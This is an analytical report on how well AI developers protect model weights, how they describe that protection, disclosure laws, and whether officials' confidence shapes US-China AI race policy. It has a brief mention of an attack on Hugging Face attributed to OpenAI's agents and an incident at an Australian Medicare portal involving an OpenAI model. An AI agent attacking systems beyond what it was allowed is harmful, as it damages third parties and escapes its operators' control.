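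The source for the 2017 leak said that the TSA had done better than in 2015. A fall in the failure rate from 95% to about 80% would mean that screeners were catching four times as many testers. But the two rounds of tests may have used different methods, and nobody has published enough detail to compare them.

Repairs were slower than the first response suggested. In 2015 the TSA set up a process for fixing agency-wide weaknesses. Its inspectors submitted nine, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them. GAO found that the TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. GAO later told Congress that DHS had added deadlines.

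Officials also relaxed some precautions because they trusted other safeguards. From 2012 the TSA greatly expanded PreCheck, a programme that gives low-risk passengers quicker screening. Under a practice called "managed inclusion", it let random members of the public use the PreCheck lanes with no assessment of their risk. Other layers of security were supposed to make up for this, but Roth found that they were often missing. The TSA had stopped using one form of managed inclusion by November 2015.

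Something similar seems to have happened with shoes. In July 2025, DHS ended a rule, in force since 2006, that required passengers to take off their shoes for screening. It said that new technology and a "multi-layered security approach" meant security would not suffer, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). The inspector general's covert tests came after the announcement. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that most of the TSA's body scanners can't scan shoes.

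DHS then made it harder to act on the finding. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, inspector general Joseph Cuffari wrote in letters that the department had classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Secretary Kristi Noem testified that DHS had already carried out all of his recommendations, but Cuffari wrote in March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this. The rule had still not returned by September, according to CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*.

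These decisions are the closest thing to risk compensation in the airport record. They don't prove that passengers are worse off overall, because better equipment can justify dropping an old rule. In The Indian Express's *US Airport Security*, the aviation security expert Jeff Price says that newer scanners are better at detecting liquid explosives, which is a reason to reconsider the limits on liquids. New scanners don't justify ending shoe checks if they can't detect what is inside shoes.

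Passengers can compensate much less, since they can do little except fly or stay at home. The article *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that many people would not have flown without the old checkpoints. If flying is safe anyway, being reassured by the checkpoints did them no harm.

### Trying to steal the weights

The deterrence argument is weaker for model weights because a thief who fails often faces few consequences. Someone caught trying to get a bomb through a checkpoint will probably go to prison, but a hacker working from abroad can usually try again. Schneier would accept a 20% failure rate at an airport. At that rate, if a plot needed five people to get through independently, all five would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. A thief who could make five independent attempts on a lab, each with a 20% chance of success, would succeed at least once 67% of the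 time. Employees are easier to deter than foreign hackers because they have jobs to lose and the police can find them.

The value of imperfect security also depends on the mix of attackers. Against amateurs and ordinary criminals, a lab may be in something like the first row of the table, where imperfect security prevents many thefts. Against a few skilled state services that adapt to whatever they find, the lab is closer to the last row. Those services may also be best able to use a stolen model. Unlike RAND's security levels, a single failure rate doesn't specify the attacker.

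Schneier inferred from the failed tests that there wasn't much risk of terrorism on planes, since attackers could apparently have got through and hardly any had tried. That reasoning works because everyone would notice a bombed airliner. A theft of model weights can go unnoticed, so a lab can't take much comfort from years without a known theft.

Labs don't seem to publish the results of test thefts, so there is no obvious counterpart to the airport figure of 67 in 70. A comparable figure would be hard to produce. An auditor can walk through a checkpoint in minutes, but a realistic attack at SL3 could take months and cost $1 million, so 70 of them could cost $70 million.

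A lab might therefore run only three tests. If all three teams failed, a similar team's chance of success could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If ten teams all failed, that limit would fall to 26%. At SL5, where attackers have up to $1 billion, a lab could not run a realistic test.

Pistole thought that unusually capable testers made airports look worse than they were. A lab's tests would have the opposite bias, because its red team is likely to be much weaker than a leading intelligence service. The team's failures would therefore make the lab look safer than it is. Its successes would be more informative, because if a small team can steal the weights, a state almost certainly can.

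## Do developers overstate their security?

Outsiders have caught few AI developers making plainly false statements about how they protect their weights. More often, a developer names a security standard without making clear which attackers it covers, and readers conclude that the weights are safer than the developer promised. Developers have also kept quiet about breaches for months, and the AI safety laws of California and New York do not require them to report a theft that has injured nobody.

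### What outsiders can check

Many AI developers promise to protect their model weights. METR, a group that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists weight security among the elements they share. Public evidence that developers keep these promises is much scarcer. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that such documents create public accountability for a model even when the most important evidence stays inside the company.

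How far an outsider can check a security claim depends on its kind.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the company means to stop | Anthropic's list for ASL-3 | The wording, and any changes to it |
| Where the weights run | Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude | Roughly, from the regions where each offers it |
| General security practice | Certificates under ISO 27001 or SOC 2, two common audit standards | That an auditor signed, and what the audit covered |
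| The level of protection | "Aligned with RAND SL2", or ASL-3 protections in place | Almost nothing |
| The past record | No known theft of weights | A leak could disprove it, but silence can't confirm it |

Claims about how well a model's weights are protected are the most important ones for deciding whether the model is safe to build, and the hardest to check. A security certificate helps less than it seems to, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its procedures, not whether those procedures would stop a determined gang.

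xAI may have made the boldest public claim. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company said its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That would include the crime syndicates RAND assigns to SL3. A month earlier, according to AI Frontiers, a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, had accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The leak doesn't refute the claim, since being able to use a model is different from having its weights, but it is a reason not to take xAI's security on trust.

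### Google's SL2 and its successor

The best-known claim about a RAND level is narrower than it sounds. It comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), which covers a version of Gemini 2.5 built for hard reasoning problems. Google could not yet tell whether Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for helping people with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google's framework called for SL2 at that threshold, and the company wrote that its security measures had "already been aligned with RAND SL2".

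SL2 is the second-lowest of RAND's five levels, so Google wasn't claiming much. It may have been understating its security, since it has written that its protection may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. By November, the reason for the statement no longer applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded after further analysis that Deep Think had not reached the threshold, and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any.

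In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Security Level 2+" as the successor to SL2. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to those in SL2. Google recommends it for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that speed up AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

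Three features of the framework make it hard to say what a claim to be at Level 2+ would mean:

- Google gives examples of the extra measures, such as background checks, sandboxes for untrusted data and an incident team on call day and night. It writes that the level "may include" them, so a company could leave any of them out.
- A footnote explains that Google's levels follow RAND's goals and principles and not its lists of concrete measures. Two companies aligned with SL2 could therefore have quite different defences.
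- Google can go ahead with a model below the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

The last of these could become circular. If two companies both used that test, each could justify weak security by pointing to the other.

Readers sometimes restate such claims more strongly than the developer did. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks", but Google's word is "recommend". AI Frontiers attributed the SL2 statement to Gemini 2.5 in general, though the card was for Deep Think. Neither error is serious, and the same defences may well protect every version of Gemini. But a board member or an official who reads only the summaries will think that Google has promised more than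 it has.

Google's newest flagship comes with far more documentation, including a 217-page safety and security report, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He also writes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Yet the mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for training, safeguards during use, account enforcement, control of the model and trusted access, but none for protecting the weights. Mowshowitz also found that Google switched between older models in its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. Choosing comparisons this way can mislead readers even if every number is accurate, though his clearest example was about flattery of users, not security.

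### The charge against Anthropic

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own security policy. The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) goes as follows:

1. Anthropic's policy promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected" against a list of attackers, which included corporate espionage teams.
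2. Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions, so copies of its weights must be in many of their data centres. Microsoft had just agreed to host it too.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering the access logs or quietly sending the weights to a different machine.
4. A competent team with the machine in its hands could read the weights out of memory. Anthropic had itself described what would make this much harder, and most of those measures were not standard in data centres.
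5. Anthropic was therefore not well protected against some of the attackers on its list.

Habryka did not consider the arrangement very reckless and wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He objected that Anthropic seemed not to be following its written policy. If people could not use the policy to predict what Anthropic would do, he wanted them to know this and to look for other ways of governing AI.

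Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka took this to mean that even an executive at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could not get the weights out, and asked whether that was correct.

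In the second answer, by Habryka's account, Clinton wrote briefly that the 14 May update, which had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, dealt with the concern. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky likewise replied that the attack was out of scope.

Clinton's two answers are compatible, because Anthropic could apply ASL-3 everywhere even if ASL-3 didn't cover threats from cloud executives. But someone who read only the first answer would have thought the weights were protected from the people Habryka was worried about, when Anthropic's position was apparently that it had never promised this.

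### What turns on "insider"

Anthropic's policy distinguished two kinds of insider without defining "insider". A "basic" insider had no access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider had such access or could request it, and Anthropic did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders. The participants in the dispute ended up with three different ideas of who counts as an insider.

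| Who is an insider? | Cloud staff who can reach the machines | Did Anthropic keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors | Outsiders whom ASL-3 must stop | Only if they could not copy the weights |
| Anyone with access to machines that process weights | Sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out | Yes, whether or not they could copy the weights |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | Mostly outsiders whom ASL-3 must stop | Only if they could not copy the weights |

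Habryka favoured the first reading. He had asked five to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and said that nobody outside Anthropic shared the company's reading. He gave a 75% chance that a neutral judge would side with him. He also asked Claude and Gemini, whose answers supported his reading, but this adds little evidence because they were interpreting the same ambiguous text. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported a broader meaning. RAND's report doesn't settle the question either, because it gives company employees as an example of insiders but almost always mentions no others.

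The difference changes how many people the promise leaves out. Habryka had expected there to be 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, but thought that a definition based on access to the machines would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is under 1% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500.

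Karnofsky did not accept the larger number, because he doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He explained that he had been thinking of authorised access, but the policy refers to access to the systems. He wrote that he wasn't sure why, "even after asking around".

After that answer, the dispute was about the last row of the table. If most cloud employees were not sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 had to stop them. Karnofsky's impression was that it did, but he added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. Habryka still thought that many people at a cloud company could take the weights if an executive helped them.

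### What the exchange settled

The exchange did not establish that Anthropic had broken its policy, because that depends on whether a data-centre team with an executive's help could copy the weights, which nobody answered publicly. Habryka's case was an inference from how data centres usually work, but Anthropic may have had special arrangements with its partners and would have had good reason not to describe them.

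It did show that the promise was unclear, even to people at Anthropic. An outsider who read in May 2025 that ASL-3 protections were in place could not have known whether they were meant to stop a technician at Amazon. This affects a trusting reader much as an overstatement would, though "overstatement" seems the wrong word because there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic was trying to mislead.

Some people who replied to Habryka thought the scenario absurd, because a company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and enormous damage to its business. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely. He put the chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But he argued that Anthropic had promised protection against types of attacker,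 whether or not they were likely to try.

Karnofsky's defence of the policy itself is stronger. Much as Anthropic had argued about insiders in May, he thought theft by a cloud company would add little to the main danger, which he saw as terrorists acting alone or in small groups. But Anthropic could have said plainly that it was leaving cloud executives out, and Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification in the next version. Habryka preferred an explicit exception for the major cloud companies. Failing that, he wanted Anthropic to use a different word or at least define the one it had used.

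Karnofsky also concluded more generally that the policy contained too much specific detail, because a company can't know in advance which measures will make the most sense. He may be right, but a less detailed policy would give outsiders less to check the company against. Habryka could make his charge only because Anthropic had published a list of attackers, and a company that promised "appropriate security" would never have faced it. Public criticism of this kind therefore falls mostly on the developers that disclose the most.

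### Breaches the public learned of late

A company can also give a false impression of its security by saying nothing. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and, according to AI Frontiers, obtained information about how the company designs its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public didn't learn of the breach until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

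OpenAI's executives, who did not inform the FBI, had three reasons for their silence. The hacker had not reached the systems that held the models, he had not taken information about customers, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The first two reasons are fairly good. The third relied on the company's own judgement of who the hacker was, and a state could have disguised its attack as the work of a lone hacker.

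In July 2023, between the meeting with staff and the newspaper report, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would invest in security to protect unreleased weights. The promise wasn't false, but officials and the public might have asked harder questions if they had known that someone had recently stolen design information from one of the companies.

The incident at Australia's Medicare portal involving an OpenAI model happened on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The first 44 to 74 days were a failure of detection, which better monitoring would have shortened. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, and better monitoring would not have shortened that delay because it was a decision, or at least a slow process.

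Other companies, and OpenAI itself, have disclosed breaches much faster. Hugging Face disclosed July's attack three days after it ended, before anyone had established that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In November 2025, OpenAI announced a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, one day after Mixpanel sent it the stolen customer data.

These cases are too few to show a pattern, but the incentives to disclose them clearly differed. Hugging Face was a victim, and the Mixpanel breach occurred at a supplier and affected customers, who expect to be told about breaches. The 2023 intrusion was embarrassing, and no customers expected to be notified. The same would be true of a quiet theft of weights.

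### Microsoft's wrong explanation

The best-documented case of an uncorrected statement about a breach comes from Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They used a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June and alerted Microsoft, which disclosed it in July.

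On 6 September 2023, Microsoft said that the key had probably ended up by accident in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails, and that the hackers had probably found it there after breaking into an engineer's account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated and reported in 2024 that Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key and had acknowledged to the board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate. Microsoft did not correct the account until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

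The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It listed the failure to correct the public statement among its reasons. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

Microsoft may well have believed its explanation when it published it. The explanation still did harm, because for six months it gave customers reason to think that Microsoft knew how the theft had happened and had fixed the cause. If a lab lost its weights and made the same mistake, its board might approve the next model, believing that engineers had blocked the route the thief had used.

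It took a government inquiry to get Microsoft to correct the statement. The investigators could ask the company repeatedly for evidence, whereas Habryka received only a short reply to an email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the board that ran the inquiry.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

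| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that a developer must report | One that results in death or bodily injury | One that results in death or bodily injury | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the company |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 5 days after the company becomes aware |
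| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Penalties also apply | The AI Act's fines cover incorrect or misleading information given to regulators |

California and New York do not require labs to report a theft that has injured no one. Suppose a lab discovers on 1 July that a thief has copied a model's weights. Under the EU code, the lab must send the regulator a first report by 6 July. If someone uses the stolen model in October to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the lab's duty to report to the two states begins only then, three months after it discovered the theft, when a warning could have helped the hospital prepare.

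New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stricter rule than California's. It covered any theft of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. Later amendments brought the law into line with California's.

The European duty has gaps too. It binds only companies that signed the code, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act itself requires every developer of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by the harm they cause. A company that had not signed could therefore argue that a theft with no visible harm doesn't qualify. Other laws may sometimes require disclosure. For example, securities rules could require a listed company such as Alphabet to tell investors about a theft that mattered to its business.

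All these deadlines start when the company finds out, so a lab that never notices a theft misses none of them. This gives a lab that suspects a theft some reason not to look too closely. Under a separate condition in Google's framework, the company aims to share information with governments if a model has reached one of its critical thresholds and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The thresholds depend on what the model can do, so the theft of a model below them would not meet this condition.

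The penalties for false statements are small in the United States. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would risk $1 million for a violation in California, compared with up to $600 million in the EU. The good-faith exception also protects most of the claims described here. Anthropic's statement about ASL-3 was reasonable on at least one reading of "insider", and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that Google's security was not "aligned" with a level that RAND never intended as a test.

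California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If that rule had been in force in November 2025, Habryka's complaint could have gone to the state's attorney general. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them too vague for anyone to prove they were broken.

### The case for saying little

Companies can make a serious case for much of this silence, because details help attackers. If a lab publishes which software guards its weights or which cloud partner has the weakest controls, a thief can use that information to plan an attack. Habryka himself chose not to press for details when Clinton wouldn't discuss Anthropic's partners, and he acknowledged that it is hard to give outsiders something they can verify without also helping attackers.

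California's law lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect their security, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Developers can also speak privately to regulators, or to the members of Congress who have written to them about weight theft.

The case for secrecy is weaker for a list of the attackers a standard doesn't cover than for a description of a security measure. The description can help a thief defeat the measure, but the list is less useful to him because an intelligence service already knows it is hard to keep out. Admitting that the standard doesn't cover cloud staff might encourage someone to try bribing them, but a competent thief would have thought of that anyway.

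News of a past breach can also help other attackers if the security hole is still open, which justifies waiting until the company has closed it, but not waiting 15 months. The risk also doesn't explain why Microsoft left its explanation of how the key was stolen uncorrected, since a correction would have told the hackers only that Microsoft didn't know how they had done it.

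## Does officials' confidence in lab security change race policy?

There is little sign so far that officials' confidence in lab security has changed race policy. American officials often describe AI as a race with China and worry that China will steal American AI. But as of November 2026, none seems to have argued publicly for moving faster because the labs' weights are safe. The claim that confidence would change policy therefore rests mostly on theory, which gives reasons to expect either faster or slower racing.

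### What theft does to the prize

Better security may encourage racing because it makes winning more valuable and losing worse. Suppose the United States and China are both trying to be first to build a decisive AI system. If the loser can steal the winner's weights within weeks, winning isn't worth much more than losing, because both countries soon have the same system. Good security prevents that theft, so both governments have more reason to race.

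Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values having the system alone at 100, sharing it with its rival at 50, and facing a rival that alone has it at 0. Racing instead of proceeding carefully raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, but the added expense and danger are equivalent to a loss of 15. If China would have an 80% chance of stealing a winning American system, and the United States could never steal a Chinese one, winning is worth 60 to the United States and losing is worth 0. Racing then gains the United States 20% of 60, or 12, which is less than the 15 it loses. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, winning is worth 90 and the gain from racing rises to 18, so racing becomes worthwhile.

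Better American security changes China's incentives by the same amount. When the weights were easy to steal, China could expect 40 even if it lost, so winning added only 60. With better security, it can expect only 10 from losing, so winning adds 90, and its gain from racing rises from 12 to 18.

False confidence works differently, because governments act on what they believe. If American officials think the chance of theft is 20% when it is really 80%, they will spend 15 on racing to gain only 12. China probably knows better than they do how good its spies are, so it has little reason to race and can save its money and wait for something to steal.

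All this assumes that the prize is exclusive possession of a system, but officials usually describe a different prize. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), justified the race on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A spy who stole one American model would not acquire its maker's customers or data centres, so weight security adds fairly little to the value of that prize, though it would add much more to the value of a decisive military advantage.

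Losing also has to be hard to undo. Chinese companies have tended to publish their models' weights. If the United States could download the winning Chinese system, losing would be worth 50 to it, and its gain from racing with secure weights would fall from 18 to 8. A government would presumably stop its companies from publishing a system it thought was decisive, but until then the Chinese companies' openness makes losing less frightening.

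Finally, officials must be able to change the pace of AI development. If competition between firms already has the labs going as fast as they can, a government's willingness to race matters less. The government can still influence the race by granting permits for data centres, restricting a rival's supply of chips, and buying what the labs make.

### What a protected lead can buy

The opposing argument is that a government with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and would like its labs to spend six months on safety tests. Stronger security makes the lead more likely to last that long. An official who expects to lose the lead anyway has little reason to use it for testing.

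A long lead also makes racing less useful. If the United States is so far ahead that racing would raise its chance of winning by only five percentage points, it gains little from racing even when the prize is large.

| Situation | What racing adds to the chance of winning | Chance that China steals the winning system | Gain from racing (cost: 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, weak security | 20 points | 80% | 12 |
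| Close race, strong security | 20 points | 20% | 18 |
| Long lead, strong security | 5 points | 20% | 4.5 |

The two arguments concern thefts at different times. A theft during the race closes the gap between the countries, while a theft after one country has won lets the other share the benefits. Weight security makes both less likely, so it gives a government more reason to race when the countries are close and gives a country that is far ahead more room for caution. The leader may still prefer to extend its lead, especially if its officials don't think AI is dangerous.

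The lead must also depend on keeping the weights secret. A developer can get around weight security through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. This requires only access to the model, which the victim sells. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July 2026 because it suggested that China was catching up. Senior officials complained of distillation, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the model's developer had used American chips smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. None of this involves copying a lab's weights, so a lab with perfect security could lose its lead in the same way.

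But some of the American lead would survive a theft. Transformer also reports leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model, could get only 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years. Stealing weights is more attractive to a company short of chips because it avoids the training, but the company would still need chips to run the model. OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total, so DeepSeek could not have run a stolen copy at nearly the same scale.

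### What officials mean by theft

American officials have worried about the theft of AI since at least spring 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported in May that the House Judiciary Committee was studying how to stop espionage against AI companies, including the theft of model weights. Two months later, in the introduction to the White House plan, Kratsios and two colleagues wrote that preventing the theft and misuse of advanced technology would take "constant vigilance" and that "the AI race is America's to win".

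The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets different security goals for military and commercial AI. Data centres that run models for the armed forces and intelligence agencies must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and the plan calls for new technical standards to achieve this. For commercial developers, it calls on agencies to help the private sector guard against hackers and insiders, without specifying how capable an attacker the defences should withstand. The call for new standards suggests that ordinary data centres were not considered secure enough for the most valuable secrets, but the plan does not conclude that labs should build those secrets more slowly.

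President Trump signed two further documents in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how quickly a model could find flaws in software. The first, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is an executive order that makes it national policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it doesn't mention model weights. Most of it concerns the defense of government and private networks, and a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine the most capable models before release.

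The second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with the labs more directly. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The government might share intelligence about threats, run joint red-team tests, and help vet staff and strengthen data centres. It might also support security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", which suggests that the drafters doubted the labs could manage by themselves. The memorandum doesn't mention weights either, and the only kind of theft it names is distillation.

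The same memorandum directs security agencies to make the best models available to their staff "without delay" and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as both a push for speed and an effort to harden the systems against theft. The officials therefore pushed for speed while treating security as unfinished. If confidence in security had produced the speed, we would expect them to have treated security as mostly solved.

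When officials talk about the theft of American AI, they mostly mean distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, and the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had promised to respond. In July, both Kratsios and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation "stealing". An official who complains that China is stealing American AI may therefore have no opinion about whether model weights are secure. The official may even think the weights are secure, and that China distils models because it can't steal them.

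The four commitments in the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are about how models behave. The companies promise to watch for dangerous abilities and to keep their models from hacking into other systems, but none of the commitments mentions people breaking in to steal a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those terms are also common in computer security, so the accord is easy to misread as covering model theft.

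Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, said the accord should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". An official could easily become more confident about protection against theft too, since auditors will have examined the labs' controls, but nobody seems to have expressed that confidence publicly. The administration's next chance to address this may be a report on AI's risks and opportunities from its new Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group has 120 days to produce it, so it would be due in early February 2027.

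### Letters without public answers

Members of Congress have asked about weights much more directly than the White House has. At the end of April 2026, the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nine companies the same nine questions and asked for answers by 20 May. The questions included whether the companies can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they have policies for telling the government about threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how that number had changed.

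Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, had questioned witnesses at a hearing that month. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026) describes the hearing's subject as China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Khanna wrote to AI developers asking for data on attempted thefts. No company seems to have published a reply to him or to the senators.

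The letters show that some legislators didn't take the labs' security for granted. They are weaker evidence that these legislators thought it was bad, since the legislators may have asked because they didn't know the answer or wanted the company to commit itself. Members of both parties asked, so the letters are less likely to have been only an attack on the administration or on particular companies.

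Data on attempted thefts could also mislead officials. Suppose one lab faces 50 attempts in a year and notices 10% of them, while another faces 20 and notices 80%. The first will report five attempts and the second 16. The lab with worse monitoring will look safer, and officials may become more confident for the wrong reason. Khanna would need to know how well each lab detects intruders before he could interpret its answer.

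The Action Plan names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the bodies that should work with developers on protecting their technology. CAISI's head resigned in July 2026 after three months. In August, Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about the agency's lack of permanent leadership, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026). Vacancies are common in government and this one doesn't prove complacency, but an administration that was very worried about weight theft might have filled the post faster.

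### Has any decision depended on weight security?

The closest thing to a decision based on confidence was the government's brief restriction of two Anthropic models. On 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

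Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic and his department reviewed the matter together. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means that something reaches a user who isn't supposed to have it. Stealing the weights would be diversion, and so would selling access to a front company. The word "now" suggests that something had improved in those 18 days, or at least that officials had learned something reassuring.

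Lutnick didn't say what the review covered, so any link to weight security is a guess. If the review did cover it, then confidence in that security helped persuade the government to allow wider use of two dangerous models. The government would then have issued the kind of licence described earlier for companies' own frameworks. But the decision was about who could use existing models, which only indirectly affects how fast anyone builds the next ones.

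Mayer Brown calls the June order unprecedented, but an earlier rule had dealt with weights explicitly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models and set security standards for storing them abroad. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its Action Plan later proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, in deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements". Both policies make good security a condition for spreading the technology more widely. Such a condition could restrict exports or make officials more willing to allow them, depending on how demanding the requirements are and whether officials would have approved the exports without them.

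Neither policy cites secure weights as a reason for the United States to build AI faster. The usual arguments for chip controls don't depend on secure weights either. Transformer's case for stricter controls, for instance, is that China needs American chips to train advanced models, so withholding them can slow China down. That argument would be weaker if China could steal the finished models, but it is still about computing power.

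The public record shows that officials want to win a race, fear theft, and sometimes make security a condition of exports. The claim that confidence in lab security leads them to race is an inference. The best direct evidence for it is still the recollection, described earlier, that some people, apparently not officials, answered worries about Chinese theft by pointing to Anthropic's promise to prevent it.

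### What silence shows about belief

Officials' public positions on the labs' security fall into four groups.

| Public position | Who has taken it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The labs are secure | Nobody clearly, though Lutnick found the diversion risks of two models acceptable | Whether he considered theft of the weights |
| The labs need the government's help | The White House, in the Action Plan and the June memorandum | How secure officials think the labs are without it |
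| The labs may be insecure | Grassley, Banks and Khanna, through their questions | Whether they have evidence of a problem |
| No stated view on weight theft | The signatories of the September accord, in the accord itself | Whether they are confident, uninterested or dealing with it elsewhere |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because outsiders can't distinguish a complacent official from a worried one who discusses the subject only in secret. Officials who know the most about weight theft are also the least free to talk about it. Some of the discussion probably is secret, since the June memorandum provides for a classified annex.

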